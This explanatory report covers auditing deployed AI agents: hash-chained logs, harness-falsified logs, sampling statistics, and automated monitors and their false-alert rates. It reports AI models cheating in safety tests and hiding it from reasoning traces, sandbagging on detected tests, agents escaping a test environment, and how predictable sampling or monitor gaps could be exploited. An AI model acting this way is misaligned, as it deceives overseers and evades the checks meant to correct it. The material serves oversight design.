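| Refund | Original log | Someone later changes £300 to £260 | The agent never records the £120 refund |
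|---|---|---|---|
| First | £300 → 300 | £260 → 260 | £300 → 300 |
| Second | £120 → 220 | £120 → 940 | No entry |
| Third | £85 → 625 | £85 → 665 | £85 → 185 |

If someone later alters the record of the first refund, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 665 instead of the stored 625 and knows the log has changed. But if the agent never records the second refund, its software calculates 185 from the start, so the auditor also gets 185 and the log passes the check.

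The toy rule is easy to cheat, because a third refund of £1,085 would also give 625. With real hash functions, such as SHA-256, finding a different entry with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. However, whoever controls the log can still change an old entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. To detect this, an outside party has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. If an auditor writes down 625 on Monday, the insurer can't change those three refunds on Tuesday without the auditor finding out.

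Hash chains add little delay. Nian and colleagues report on a system that checks each tool call before it runs and stores a signed, hash-chained record of it. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. They rank signed records as the strongest protection on a four-level scale, above hash-chained records, records that software can only add to, and unprotected records. A signed entry can still be false, because the signature only shows who vouched for it.

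Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a harness, the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its log. They added a hash chain to one coding agent's harness and made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check.

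Harnesses can also omit events from their logs unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar kind of rejection left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those logs showed the gaps.

### A second record

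Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a log is false. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 logs and gave the altered and original versions to three AI models in separate sessions. One model noticed 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another noticed 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the originals. The models still identified the underlying software fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, so a log can help with repairs even when it is poor evidence of what the agent did.

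Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed separate software at the two points a harness can't avoid, where it exchanges messages with the model and where it starts programs or changes files. In their cleanest test, with all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate depended on which harmless differences the researchers told the software to ignore. It flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs with the exemptions they had named in advance, and only one after they read the logs and added more exemptions.

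The second record needs to cover actions as well as messages. In 14 runs, the researchers set a harness to change the output of any failed software test to a pass before the model or the log received it. The record of messages therefore contained the same false result. But the record of programs included the code that each test returns when it finishes, which revealed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the refund agent, the bank's records would serve as the record of actions.

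These were short coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The comparison also depends on how independent the second record is, because an insurer that controls both records can change both. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges and found that all of them matched, but a provider that keeps no data couldn't supply such copies. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined came with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

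### Reconstructing an incident

Complete records matter most when nobody knew in advance what to look for, as when Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins. Investigators may still be able to recover some information without logs if the developer prepares for it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly alters each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with a secret key can later work out which agent wrote which passage of a joint report. With four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text, measured in the small units that language models process. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, its score for identifying the right agent was only 22 to 24 per cent, though the comparison methods scored at most about 4 per cent. The method can't show whether the agents followed a policy, and it can't repair a falsified record.

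### What the law and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The Act specifies the contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include when someone used the system, the database it searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

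Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Financial institutions must store these logs with the documents that financial regulation already requires. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for deployers. A provider whose contract forbids it to keep data may therefore have no logs, which leaves the duty with the deployer. The motor insurer's refund agent would probably fall outside these rules, since the only insurance uses the Act lists as high-risk are risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

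None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them a few days before the deadline. They will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. According to Modulos, which sells compliance software, systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

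Technical standards may eventually specify the log contents that the Act leaves open. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao couldn't read either standard, and found that other available guidance doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

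The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further than the Act on what a log should contain. Its companion report on AI agents makes auditability one of ten principles. Authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after its work. Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced the agent. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering. Where several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating software should keep their records consistent. The list would cover most of the refund's eight fields, but protection against tampering would not have exposed any of the 28 false logs that passed their own hash-chain checks.

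### Cost, privacy and retention

Srikumar and Nguyen argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that a bank using agents to sign up clients would find it impractically expensive to keep and process a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They don't estimate the cost of storage, which may be the smaller part. If an insurer makes a million decisions a week and each leaves 2 megabytes of records, six months of records would take up 52 terabytes. Dai and colleagues' second record took up between 1.08 and 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, so adding one would bring the total to between 108 and 197 terabytes. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte a month, the insurer would pay about $2,700 to $4,900 a month, probably less than it pays one reviewer. Searching the records, matching them with other companies' records and keeping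 them secure would cost more, and including video would multiply the storage bill.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend keeping more detailed logs for riskier agents. A loan agent that checks compliance with the law should have more detailed logs than an agent that summarises meetings. They point out that cybersecurity teams learned to log perhaps one in every 1,000 packets of network traffic. That is enough to detect unusual patterns, but a customer who disputes her refund needs the log of her own case. Leaving out fields to save money also makes it impossible to answer questions that depend on those fields later.

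Detailed logs can also harm the people they describe. The refund log contains the customer's bank account and perhaps her reason for selling the car, such as an illness that stops her driving. A thief would find all of this in one place. Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared log format to specify from the start what organisations store, who can read it and for how long. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields that the decision rule needs. In the email example, the mail gateway stores only a fingerprint of each attachment, which is enough to check that the agent sent the approved document but not to recover the document if nobody keeps it.

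Deleting personal data from a hash chain makes the chain fail its check, as if someone had tampered with it. The insurer can avoid this by storing customers' details separately and putting only hashes of those details in the chain. After it deletes the details, the chain still passes its check, and an auditor can see that something was there but can't read it. For short details such as account numbers, the software must mix in a random secret before calculating the hash, and delete the secret along with the details. Otherwise somebody could try every possible account number until one matched.

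Six months is also much shorter than the time a customer in England has to sue for breach of contract, which is normally six years. The insurer could delete her message and bank details after six months but keep the amount, the approval and the version of the terms for six years. Those fields would still show that the agent applied the wrong terms, but not whether she had told it about an illness that entitled her to a refund without the fee.

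## What a sample of decisions can show

Even with perfect logs, supervisors can read only a small sample of a busy AI system's decisions, so they have to judge the rest from that sample. What they can conclude depends mainly on how they chose the sample and how many decisions it contains, and much less on its share of the total.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. The motor insurer could number the 30,000 claims that its agent decided in September and have a computer pick 300 of the numbers at random. The first 300 decisions of the month would all come from 1 September and would miss anything that happens only at weekends. If handlers chose the files, they might avoid long ones. Handlers also shouldn't swap a sampled file that is hard to judge for an easier one, and the auditor shouldn't replace decisions that left no record,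 since these may be worse than the rest.

Random selection ignores everything about the decisions, including features that nobody has thought of. A bad decision is as likely to enter the sample as a good one, so the sample's fault rate will probably be close to the true one. If handlers find 12 bad decisions among 300, the estimate is 4 per cent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

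Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. Here the range is 1.8 to 6.2 per cent. The handlers would have to read four times as many decisions to halve the margin.

The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions, which matters only when the sample is a large part of that total. A sample of 300 decisions out of a million therefore gives nearly the same precision as 300 out of 30,000. An insurer that makes a million decisions a week could estimate its error rate to within about two percentage points by reading 0.03 per cent of them.

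### A sample without faults

Suppose the handlers read 300 random decisions and find nothing wrong. The fault rate may still be above zero. If it were 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 good decisions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If it were 2 per cent, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent. The insurer can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For any sample of n decisions without a fault, the highest rate that remains plausible is the value of p for which

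(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this insurer's rate is below 1 per cent. That probability would also depend on what was known about the agent beforehand.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any claim that a drug caused no serious harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. For an auditor, the first question is about the recognition rate. If handlers recognise only six in ten of the bad decisions they read, 300 clean readings count as only 180, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that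 the rule also works for subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 claims involved electric cars, the insurer can't rule out a fault rate of nearly 10 per cent for those claims.

The more failures a test finds, the more runs it takes to show that a system's failure rate is low. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI systems that learn by trial and error, calculates how many runs are needed to show with 90 per cent confidence that a system fails less than 5 per cent of the time. The test needs 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. But the tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. If a tester starts with 45, extends the test to 77 after one failure and then to 105 after a second, a system that fails exactly 5 per cent of the time has about an 18 per cent chance of passing, instead of 10 per cent.

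Auditors can also use a sample to estimate the chance that the next decision contains a kind of fault nobody has seen yet. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the number of decisions sampled. If 300 decisions contain six such kinds, the chance is about 6 in 300, or 2 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the auditor checks the results. On records of AI agents' work, this limit was tighter than those from two methods based on Good-Turing. The result depends on how finely the auditor sorts faults into kinds, so the categories were fixed before the methods were compared.

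### Looking for rare faults

The same arithmetic gives the number of decisions handlers must read for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault of a given frequency. The last column assumes that a reviewer reads 180 decisions a week.

| Frequency of the fault | Readings if handlers recognise every fault | Readings if they recognise six in ten | Weeks of work for one reviewer at six in ten |
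|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 500 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 28 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 278 |

A single reviewer would need more than five years to find a fault that affects one decision in 10,000. In a deployment that makes a million decisions a week, that fault would produce 100 bad decisions every week.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to safety tests before release, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates of harm, one half the other. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, 520 clean tests multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same number of clean tests multiplies the odds by only 1.3. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean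 tests wouldn't double the odds. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger tests.

### Thirty papers per step

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used much smaller samples to check its AI agents, which reviewed the published experiments on how well people perform tasks with generative AI. The agents screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 papers and kept 2,403. They then read the full papers, kept 420, and extracted 1,955 results.

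The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each of the three steps. They call this a "sanity check" and don't report how many errors they found. They also had a second agent, built on another company's model, check 30 randomly chosen papers at each step.

| Step | Papers handled | Disagreements in the second agent's 30 | Plausible disagreement rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | 15,495 | 3 | 2% to 27% |
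| Reviewing full papers | 2,403 | 5 | 6% to 35% |
| Extracting results | 420 | 0 | Up to 10% |

A disagreement isn't necessarily an error. At screening, the disagreements were borderline cases, and at full review the second agent couldn't obtain the papers concerned. But even a sample of 30 papers with no errors would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. At that rate, there would be about 1,500 wrong decisions at screening, or about 40 papers with wrongly extracted results.

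A random sample of the screening decisions also consists mostly of rejections, about 25 out of 30. If the screening agent had wrongly rejected 1 per cent of the papers it discarded, it would have lost 131 papers, and a sample with 25 rejections would have a 78 per cent chance of including none of them. Only about one in six papers that pass screening end up in the analysis, so the analysis might have lost about 23 papers. That probably wouldn't overturn the main findings, but the audits would most likely have missed it. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger, independent audits that would also count missed papers. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, an audit would have to check 300 papers at each step and find no errors.

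### Reading more of the decisions that matter most

An auditor doesn't have to give every decision the same chance of selection. Suppose that 1,000 of an insurer's 100,000 decisions involve large sums. Handlers read all 1,000 and find 20 bad ones. They also read a random 990 of the other 99,000 and find two bad ones. Each decision in the second group stands for 100 decisions, so the estimated number of bad decisions is

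20 × 1 + 2 × 100 = 220, or 0.22 per cent.

Without these weights, the share of bad decisions is 22 out of 1,990, or 1.1 per cent, which is five times too high because the handlers deliberately read more of the large claims. A decision's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so the auditor has to know that chance for every decision, and it can never be zero. When OpenAI sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that its first checks let through to a second reviewer, each problem the reviewer finds represents about 20 in that activity.

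The total of 220 is a rough estimate. Finding two bad decisions in a sample of 990 is compatible with anything from about 24 to 720 in the whole group, so the total could be between about 44 and 740. A simple random sample of 1,990 would have estimated the number of bad decisions slightly more precisely, but it would have had a two-in-three chance of missing all 20 bad large decisions.

Weighted sampling works better for estimating how much money the insurer lost. If a bad large decision costs £10,000 and any other bad decision costs £100, the handlers know that the large ones cost £200,000. The others cost an estimated £20,000, with a range of £2,400 to £72,000. The insurer can therefore put the total loss between about £202,000 and £272,000, even though it hardly knows how many bad decisions there were.

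### Correcting a monitor's labels

Software can label every decision, including those nobody reads. Suppose an automated monitor flags 4.0 per cent of a month's 100,000 decisions as bad. The true fault rate may be quite different, because the monitor flags some good decisions and misses some bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this problem in research that uses one language model to grade another. If the grader accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers, a system that gets everything wrong will still appear to get 30 per cent right.

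A sample read by people can correct the monitor's figure. Handlers read a random 1,000 of the decisions, of which the monitor had flagged 44, or 4.4 per cent. They judge that 19 are bad, or 1.9 per cent. In the sample, then, the monitor overstated the fault rate by 2.5 points. Subtracting this error from the monitor's overall figure gives

4.0 − (4.4 − 1.9) = 1.5 per cent.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed and named this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The estimate is right on average no matter how poor the monitor is, because the sample measures the monitor's errors as well as the agent's.

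The estimate of 1.5 per cent is preferable to the 1.9 per cent that people found in the sample, because the sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged decisions than the month as a whole, and so probably a higher share of bad ones. But the plain method corrects too much if most flags are false, as they would be if 17 of the 44 flagged decisions were bad, along with two of the other 956.

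| Method | Estimated fault rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers' readings alone | 1.9% | ±0.8 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.5% | ±1.0 points |
| The same, giving the monitor's labels a weight of 0.38 | 1.7% | ±0.7 points |

With these figures, the insurer would do better to ignore the monitor than to use the plain method. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this weakness by multiplying the monitor's labels by a weight calculated from the data. A useless monitor gets a weight close to zero, so in large samples the result is essentially never worse than using the handlers' readings alone.

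For yes-or-no labels, a simpler calculation helps explain the weighted version. In the sample, 39 per cent of the flagged decisions and 0.2 per cent of the others were bad. Applying these shares to the month's 4,000 flagged and 96,000 unflagged decisions gives about 1,750 bad decisions, or 1.7 per cent. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the two calculations are equivalent in large samples. They also find both calculations more precise than an older correction from epidemiology, which works backwards from the monitor's estimated error rates.

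Without the monitor in this example, the handlers would have to read about 490 more decisions to reach the same precision. A better monitor would save them far more reading. If it had flagged only 20 of the 1,000 decisions, 18 of them correctly, and missed one bad decision, the margin would shrink to about 0.3 points. Handlers working alone would need to read about 6,000 decisions to match that.

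The correction fails if the monitor's labels influence which decisions people read. If handlers pick flagged decisions more often, they see an unrepresentative share of bad ones, and the auditor then has to weight their findings, as with the large claims. The correction also goes out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one human-read sample to correct the results of several models can bias those results. If the insurer's agent moves to a new model in October, the monitor may make different mistakes when it labels the new model's decisions, and September's correction of 2.5 points may be wrong.

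### Decisions that come in groups

The formulas so far treat each decision an auditor reads as a separate piece of evidence. But an AI agent often makes many decisions in one session, and a mistake at the start can affect all of them. If the agent loads an old version of the policy terms and then decides 50 claims, an auditor who reads all 50 learns less than one who reads 50 claims, each from a different session.

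Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if decisions in the same session are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are all good or all bad together. The number of independent decisions that a sample is worth is

number read ÷ (1 + (decisions per session − 1) × correlation).

If an auditor reads 50 decisions from each of 20 sessions and the correlation within sessions is 0.1, the 1,000 readings are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ 5.9, or about 169, independent readings. If the auditor finds no fault, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the fault rate of about 1.8 per cent, instead of the 0.3 per cent that 1,000 independent readings would give. Ten decisions from each of 100 sessions would be equivalent to about 526 independent readings, and one from each of 1,000 sessions would be equivalent to the full 1,000.

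An auditor can still save time by reading several decisions per session, because understanding what happened in a session takes time. Suppose it takes nine minutes to understand a session and one more minute to judge each decision in it. Reading one decision per session then takes ten minutes for each independent decision's worth of evidence. Reading all 50 takes about seven minutes for the same amount of evidence, and reading nine takes the least time, at 3.6 minutes. If the decisions in a session were more alike, the auditor should read fewer from each session and open more sessions.

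The extraction step in *AutoAnalysis* has the same structure. Thirty papers would contain about 140 results on average, but an agent that misunderstands a paper's design may get all of that paper's results wrong, so the limit of about 10 per cent is based on the number of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues group results by experiment in their main analysis to allow for this kind of dependence between results.

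### When the sample differs from the rest

All these calculations assume that the unread decisions are like the ones the auditor read. Random selection ensures this only for decisions the auditor could have drawn. Claims settled by telephone without a transcript could not have entered the September sample, and neither could any claim from October. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates limits on the risk that an AI agent completes a dangerous task, states that such limits hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, including that results carry over from the test to other conditions.

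When an organisation changes the rule for which decisions its agent makes alone, it should also change what it samples. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a pilot in which experts grade an AI system's answers so that the organisation can choose a rule for releasing later answers without review. To test a rule, the experts must grade answers that the rule would release. An insurer might find almost no errors among refusals in which its agent was at least 95 per cent confident, and then lower the threshold to 90 per cent. The earlier sample would contain none of the newly permitted refusals, which are likely to be wrong more often.

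AI systems may also behave differently when they can tell that somebody is checking. Kaur points out that some models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Auditors can guard against this well by drawing the sample after the agent has acted, because the agent then can't tell from a claim whether anyone will read it. But if auditors read only claims above £1,000 and the agent has access to their instructions, it could behave well on those claims and badly on smaller ones. If small claims had even a slight chance of selection, the agent could not be sure that any of them would go unread.

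### Repeated faults and single harms

Sampling is much better at finding a fault that recurs than at preventing any particular harm. With the insurer's original arrangements, the chance of catching any one bad decision is 2.85 per cent. If the agent makes the same mistake 100 times and the handlers have an independent chance of catching it each time, the chance that they catch it at least once is

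1 − (1 − 0.0285)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94.

The handlers have an even chance of catching a repeated mistake by the time the agent has made it 24 times, and on average they first catch it at about the 35th. If the mistake affects 20 claims a day, catching it takes less than two days on average, plus however long the files wait for a reader. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake only once, the handlers have a 97% chance of missing it.

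The figure of 94 per cent may be too optimistic, because the chances of recognising each occurrence of a fault may not be independent. A recognition rate of six in ten could mean that handlers spot each kind of fault 60 per cent of the time, or that they always spot 60 per cent of the kinds and never spot the rest, perhaps because they work from the same outdated terms as the agent. In the second case, the chance of catching a fault that recurs 100 times is only about 60 per cent, and further repeats would hardly raise it. Handlers also have to realise that the fault recurs. If a handler corrects one wrongly refused claim and moves on, the agent will go on refusing others like it.

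In *Low-stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) describes when it is enough to correct an AI system after it makes mistakes. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system must also be unable to do anything quickly that prevents its correction, such as corrupting its own training or taking control of resources.

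He expresses this with three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes, ρ is the most that any one decision can change the outcome, and k is the number of decisions it makes before developers can retrain it on the results of an earlier one. In a low-stakes situation, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

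Because of the square root, four times as many decisions only double this limit, so the average loss per decision falls as the system learns. But the limit is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system could do before anyone corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano can't prove that neural networks, which most current AI systems use, learn well enough to meet this goal, though he thinks it reasonable to expect something similar.

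The quantities in his post, which is about training AI systems, also help an auditor decide whether sampling is enough. Suppose the insurer's agent can pay up to £2,000 per claim, and a fault takes two weeks to find and correct. At 1,000 claims a day, the agent decides 14,000 claims in that time. If it wrongly pays the maximum on 2 per cent of them, the insurer loses £560,000. At a million claims a week, the loss would be £80 million. Because k counts decisions instead of days, it rises with the volume of claims. A deployment that grows may therefore stop being low-stakes, even if each decision is as small as before, unless its supervisors also become faster.

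Keeping the stakes of each decision low doesn't help much if nobody can recognise the bad decisions. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. He argues that AI systems could still do great damage there if people didn't understand the steps. Reviewers in that world could read a random sample of the steps and approve every one.

He divides the problem of making AI systems safe into a low-stakes part and a part that deals with catastrophes. Organisations can sometimes move a decision from the second part to the first by limiting what the system can do. The insurer's £2,000 limit does this for payments. But if the agent also has permission to delete the customer database and does so, reading a random 5 per cent of its actions a week later won't restore the data. The insurer needs to withdraw that permission or require a person's approval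 before the agent can use it.

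## Automated monitors and the alerts they produce

An automated monitor is a program that checks an AI system's decisions and blocks those that look bad or sends them to a person. It can check every decision that leaves a record, which no human staff could do at a million decisions a week. With a good monitor, reviewers can see most of the bad decisions while reading a small fraction of the total. But bad decisions are usually rare, so even a monitor that seldom makes mistakes can produce far more false alerts than true ones.

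### What a monitor reads

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as flagging every payment above a certain amount. Others use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort records into categories such as "normal" and "suspicious". A language model can do the same job from written instructions. An insurer could give it the claims policy and the record of one claim, and ask it to rate how likely it is that the AI agent broke the policy.

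If the agent pays £1,400 for a damaged bumper without opening the customer's photographs, a monitor that reads the agent's actions could flag the missing step. The reasoning trace might show whether the agent skipped the photographs to save time or because a handler had already checked them. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Probes need little extra computation because the model produces these numbers anyway, but an insurer that rents its agent from a provider normally has no access to the numbers. If several agents share the work, a monitor can also read the messages they send one another.

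*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, examines each of these sources of evidence and how it might weaken. A summary with the same title (Taylor, 2026) describes reasoning traces as the most informative source at present. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight for tasks in which a harmful action is obviously incriminating. For example, a payment to an account that belongs to no customer would be suspicious by itself, but refusing a valid claim looks much like refusing a fraudulent one. A few companies have begun to use simple probes in their products, while more advanced ways of examining a model's internal activity are still experimental.

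### How far reasoning traces can be relied on

AISI put five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. All five cheated, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI defines cheating as breaking a stated rule or going outside the bounds of the task to reach the goal. The cheating often didn't appear in the reasoning traces. Some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated, and when AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports. In other runs, the trace showed a model considering whether an action counted as cheating before taking it.

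A trace that mentions a fault is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. If traces mention the fault in 40 per cent of bad decisions and never in good ones, a trace that mentions it shows that the decision was bad, but a trace that doesn't lowers the odds of a bad decision by only 40 per cent. AISI uses both human reviewers and an automated monitor to check runs, and treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

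Training can also make traces less reliable. If developers penalise a model whenever its trace reveals misconduct, the model may learn to leave the misconduct out of the trace instead of stopping it. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says its monitors' alerts therefore don't change the reward a model receives in training. Even so, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

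### Why most alerts are false

A monitor usually gives each record a score, say from 0 to 100, and sends people the records that score above a threshold. A score of 90 can be read as a 90 per cent chance that the decision was bad only if somebody has checked the scores against decisions already known to be good or bad. Lowering the threshold catches more bad decisions but also flags more good ones.

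Suppose an AI system takes 1,000,000 actions in a week, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor flags 90 per cent of the bad actions and 1 per cent of the good ones. Reviewers receive 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is true. In general,

share of alerts that are true = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of actions that are bad, d is the share of bad actions the monitor flags, and f is the share of good actions it flags. The result depends heavily on b. If 5 per cent of the actions were bad instead of 0.01 per cent, 83 per cent of the same monitor's alerts would be true.

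The table shows the effect of moving the threshold and then of replacing the monitor with a better one. As before, a reviewer reads 180 records a week.

| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: flags 99% of bad actions, 5% of good ones | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 278 |
| Middle threshold: 90% and 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 56 |
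| High threshold: 60% and 0.1% | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 6 |
| Better monitor: 90% and 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 6 |

Raising the threshold from middle to high reduces the number of reviewers needed by 50, but the monitor then misses 30 more bad actions. Switching to the better monitor reduces the number of reviewers by the same amount without missing any more bad actions. Most of its alerts are still false. For half of them to be true, it could flag only about one in 11,000 good actions.

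A monitor can still be worth having when 99 per cent of its alerts are false. Reviewers who read at random would need about 10,000 readings to find one bad action, but at the middle threshold they need about 112. With 28 reviewers, the organisation could read half of those alerts and see 45 of the 100 bad actions. The same reviewers reading at random would see one every two weeks. If they recognise six in ten of the bad actions they read, the chance of catching one rises from 0.3 to 27 per cent. (It may rise less than that, because people who read mostly false alerts can stop looking closely.)

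OpenAI's early figures for its internal coding agents were much lower than those in the example. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reads each session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. Over five months it examined tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. People can easily read that many alerts in that time, but the count doesn't show how many bad sessions the monitor missed.

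### Screening in stages

An organisation can reduce false alerts by having a second, more careful monitor check what the first one flags. Suppose the first monitor, which is cheap to run and deliberately oversensitive, flags 95 per cent of the 100 bad actions and 5 per cent of the good ones. It then passes about 50,000 records to the second monitor, a language model that reads the whole file and flags 95 per cent of the bad actions it receives and 2 per cent of the good ones. Reviewers get 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, the same as with the better monitor in the table.

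If the language model read all million records by itself, it would flag 95 bad actions, but also about 20,000 good ones. If it costs 100 times as much per record as the first monitor, running the two stages together costs about 6 per cent as much as running the language model on every record. OpenAI's staged monitoring also starts with cheap checks, and it ends with AI investigators and human responders.

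This calculation assumes that the second monitor is no more likely to be wrong about the good actions the first wrongly flagged than about other good actions. If both flag any claim with an unusual photograph, the second might confirm 20 per cent of the first's false alerts instead of 2 per cent. The reviewers would be back to 10,000 false alerts, and the organisation would be paying for two monitors. The second monitor helps most when it has evidence the first lacked, such as the policy document or the bank's confirmation.

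The first stage also misses five of the 100 bad actions, so even a perfect second monitor and perfect reviewers could catch at most 95. Those five may all be of one kind, such as wrongful refusals that a screen for overpayments would not flag, so the insurer still needs to sample unflagged decisions.

Supervisors also miss decisions that never reach the first stage of monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not running on the tests in which the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on OpenAI's account of the incident.

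### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A monitor that blocks bad actions must check each action before it takes effect. Blocking can prevent irreversible harm, but it slows the agent and stops some legitimate work. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would hold up about 10,000 good actions a week in the example. The same false alarms in a later review would take up reviewers' time, but customers wouldn't notice them.

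A rule-based check like the one Nian and colleagues describe adds almost no delay, but a language model may need a few seconds per check. At two seconds per check, a customer would wait 12 seconds longer if the claims agent made six consequential choices per claim. A coding agent that makes 500 tool calls in a session would lose nearly 17 minutes, unless the company checked only the riskiest calls.

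Blocking has become much cheaper, at least for one use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers designed to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In January 2026 it reported that a staged version added about 1 per cent and refused about one in 2,000 ordinary requests. These classifiers screen conversations for a narrow range of subjects. Judging whether an agent has followed an insurer's policy over a long session would probably cost more.

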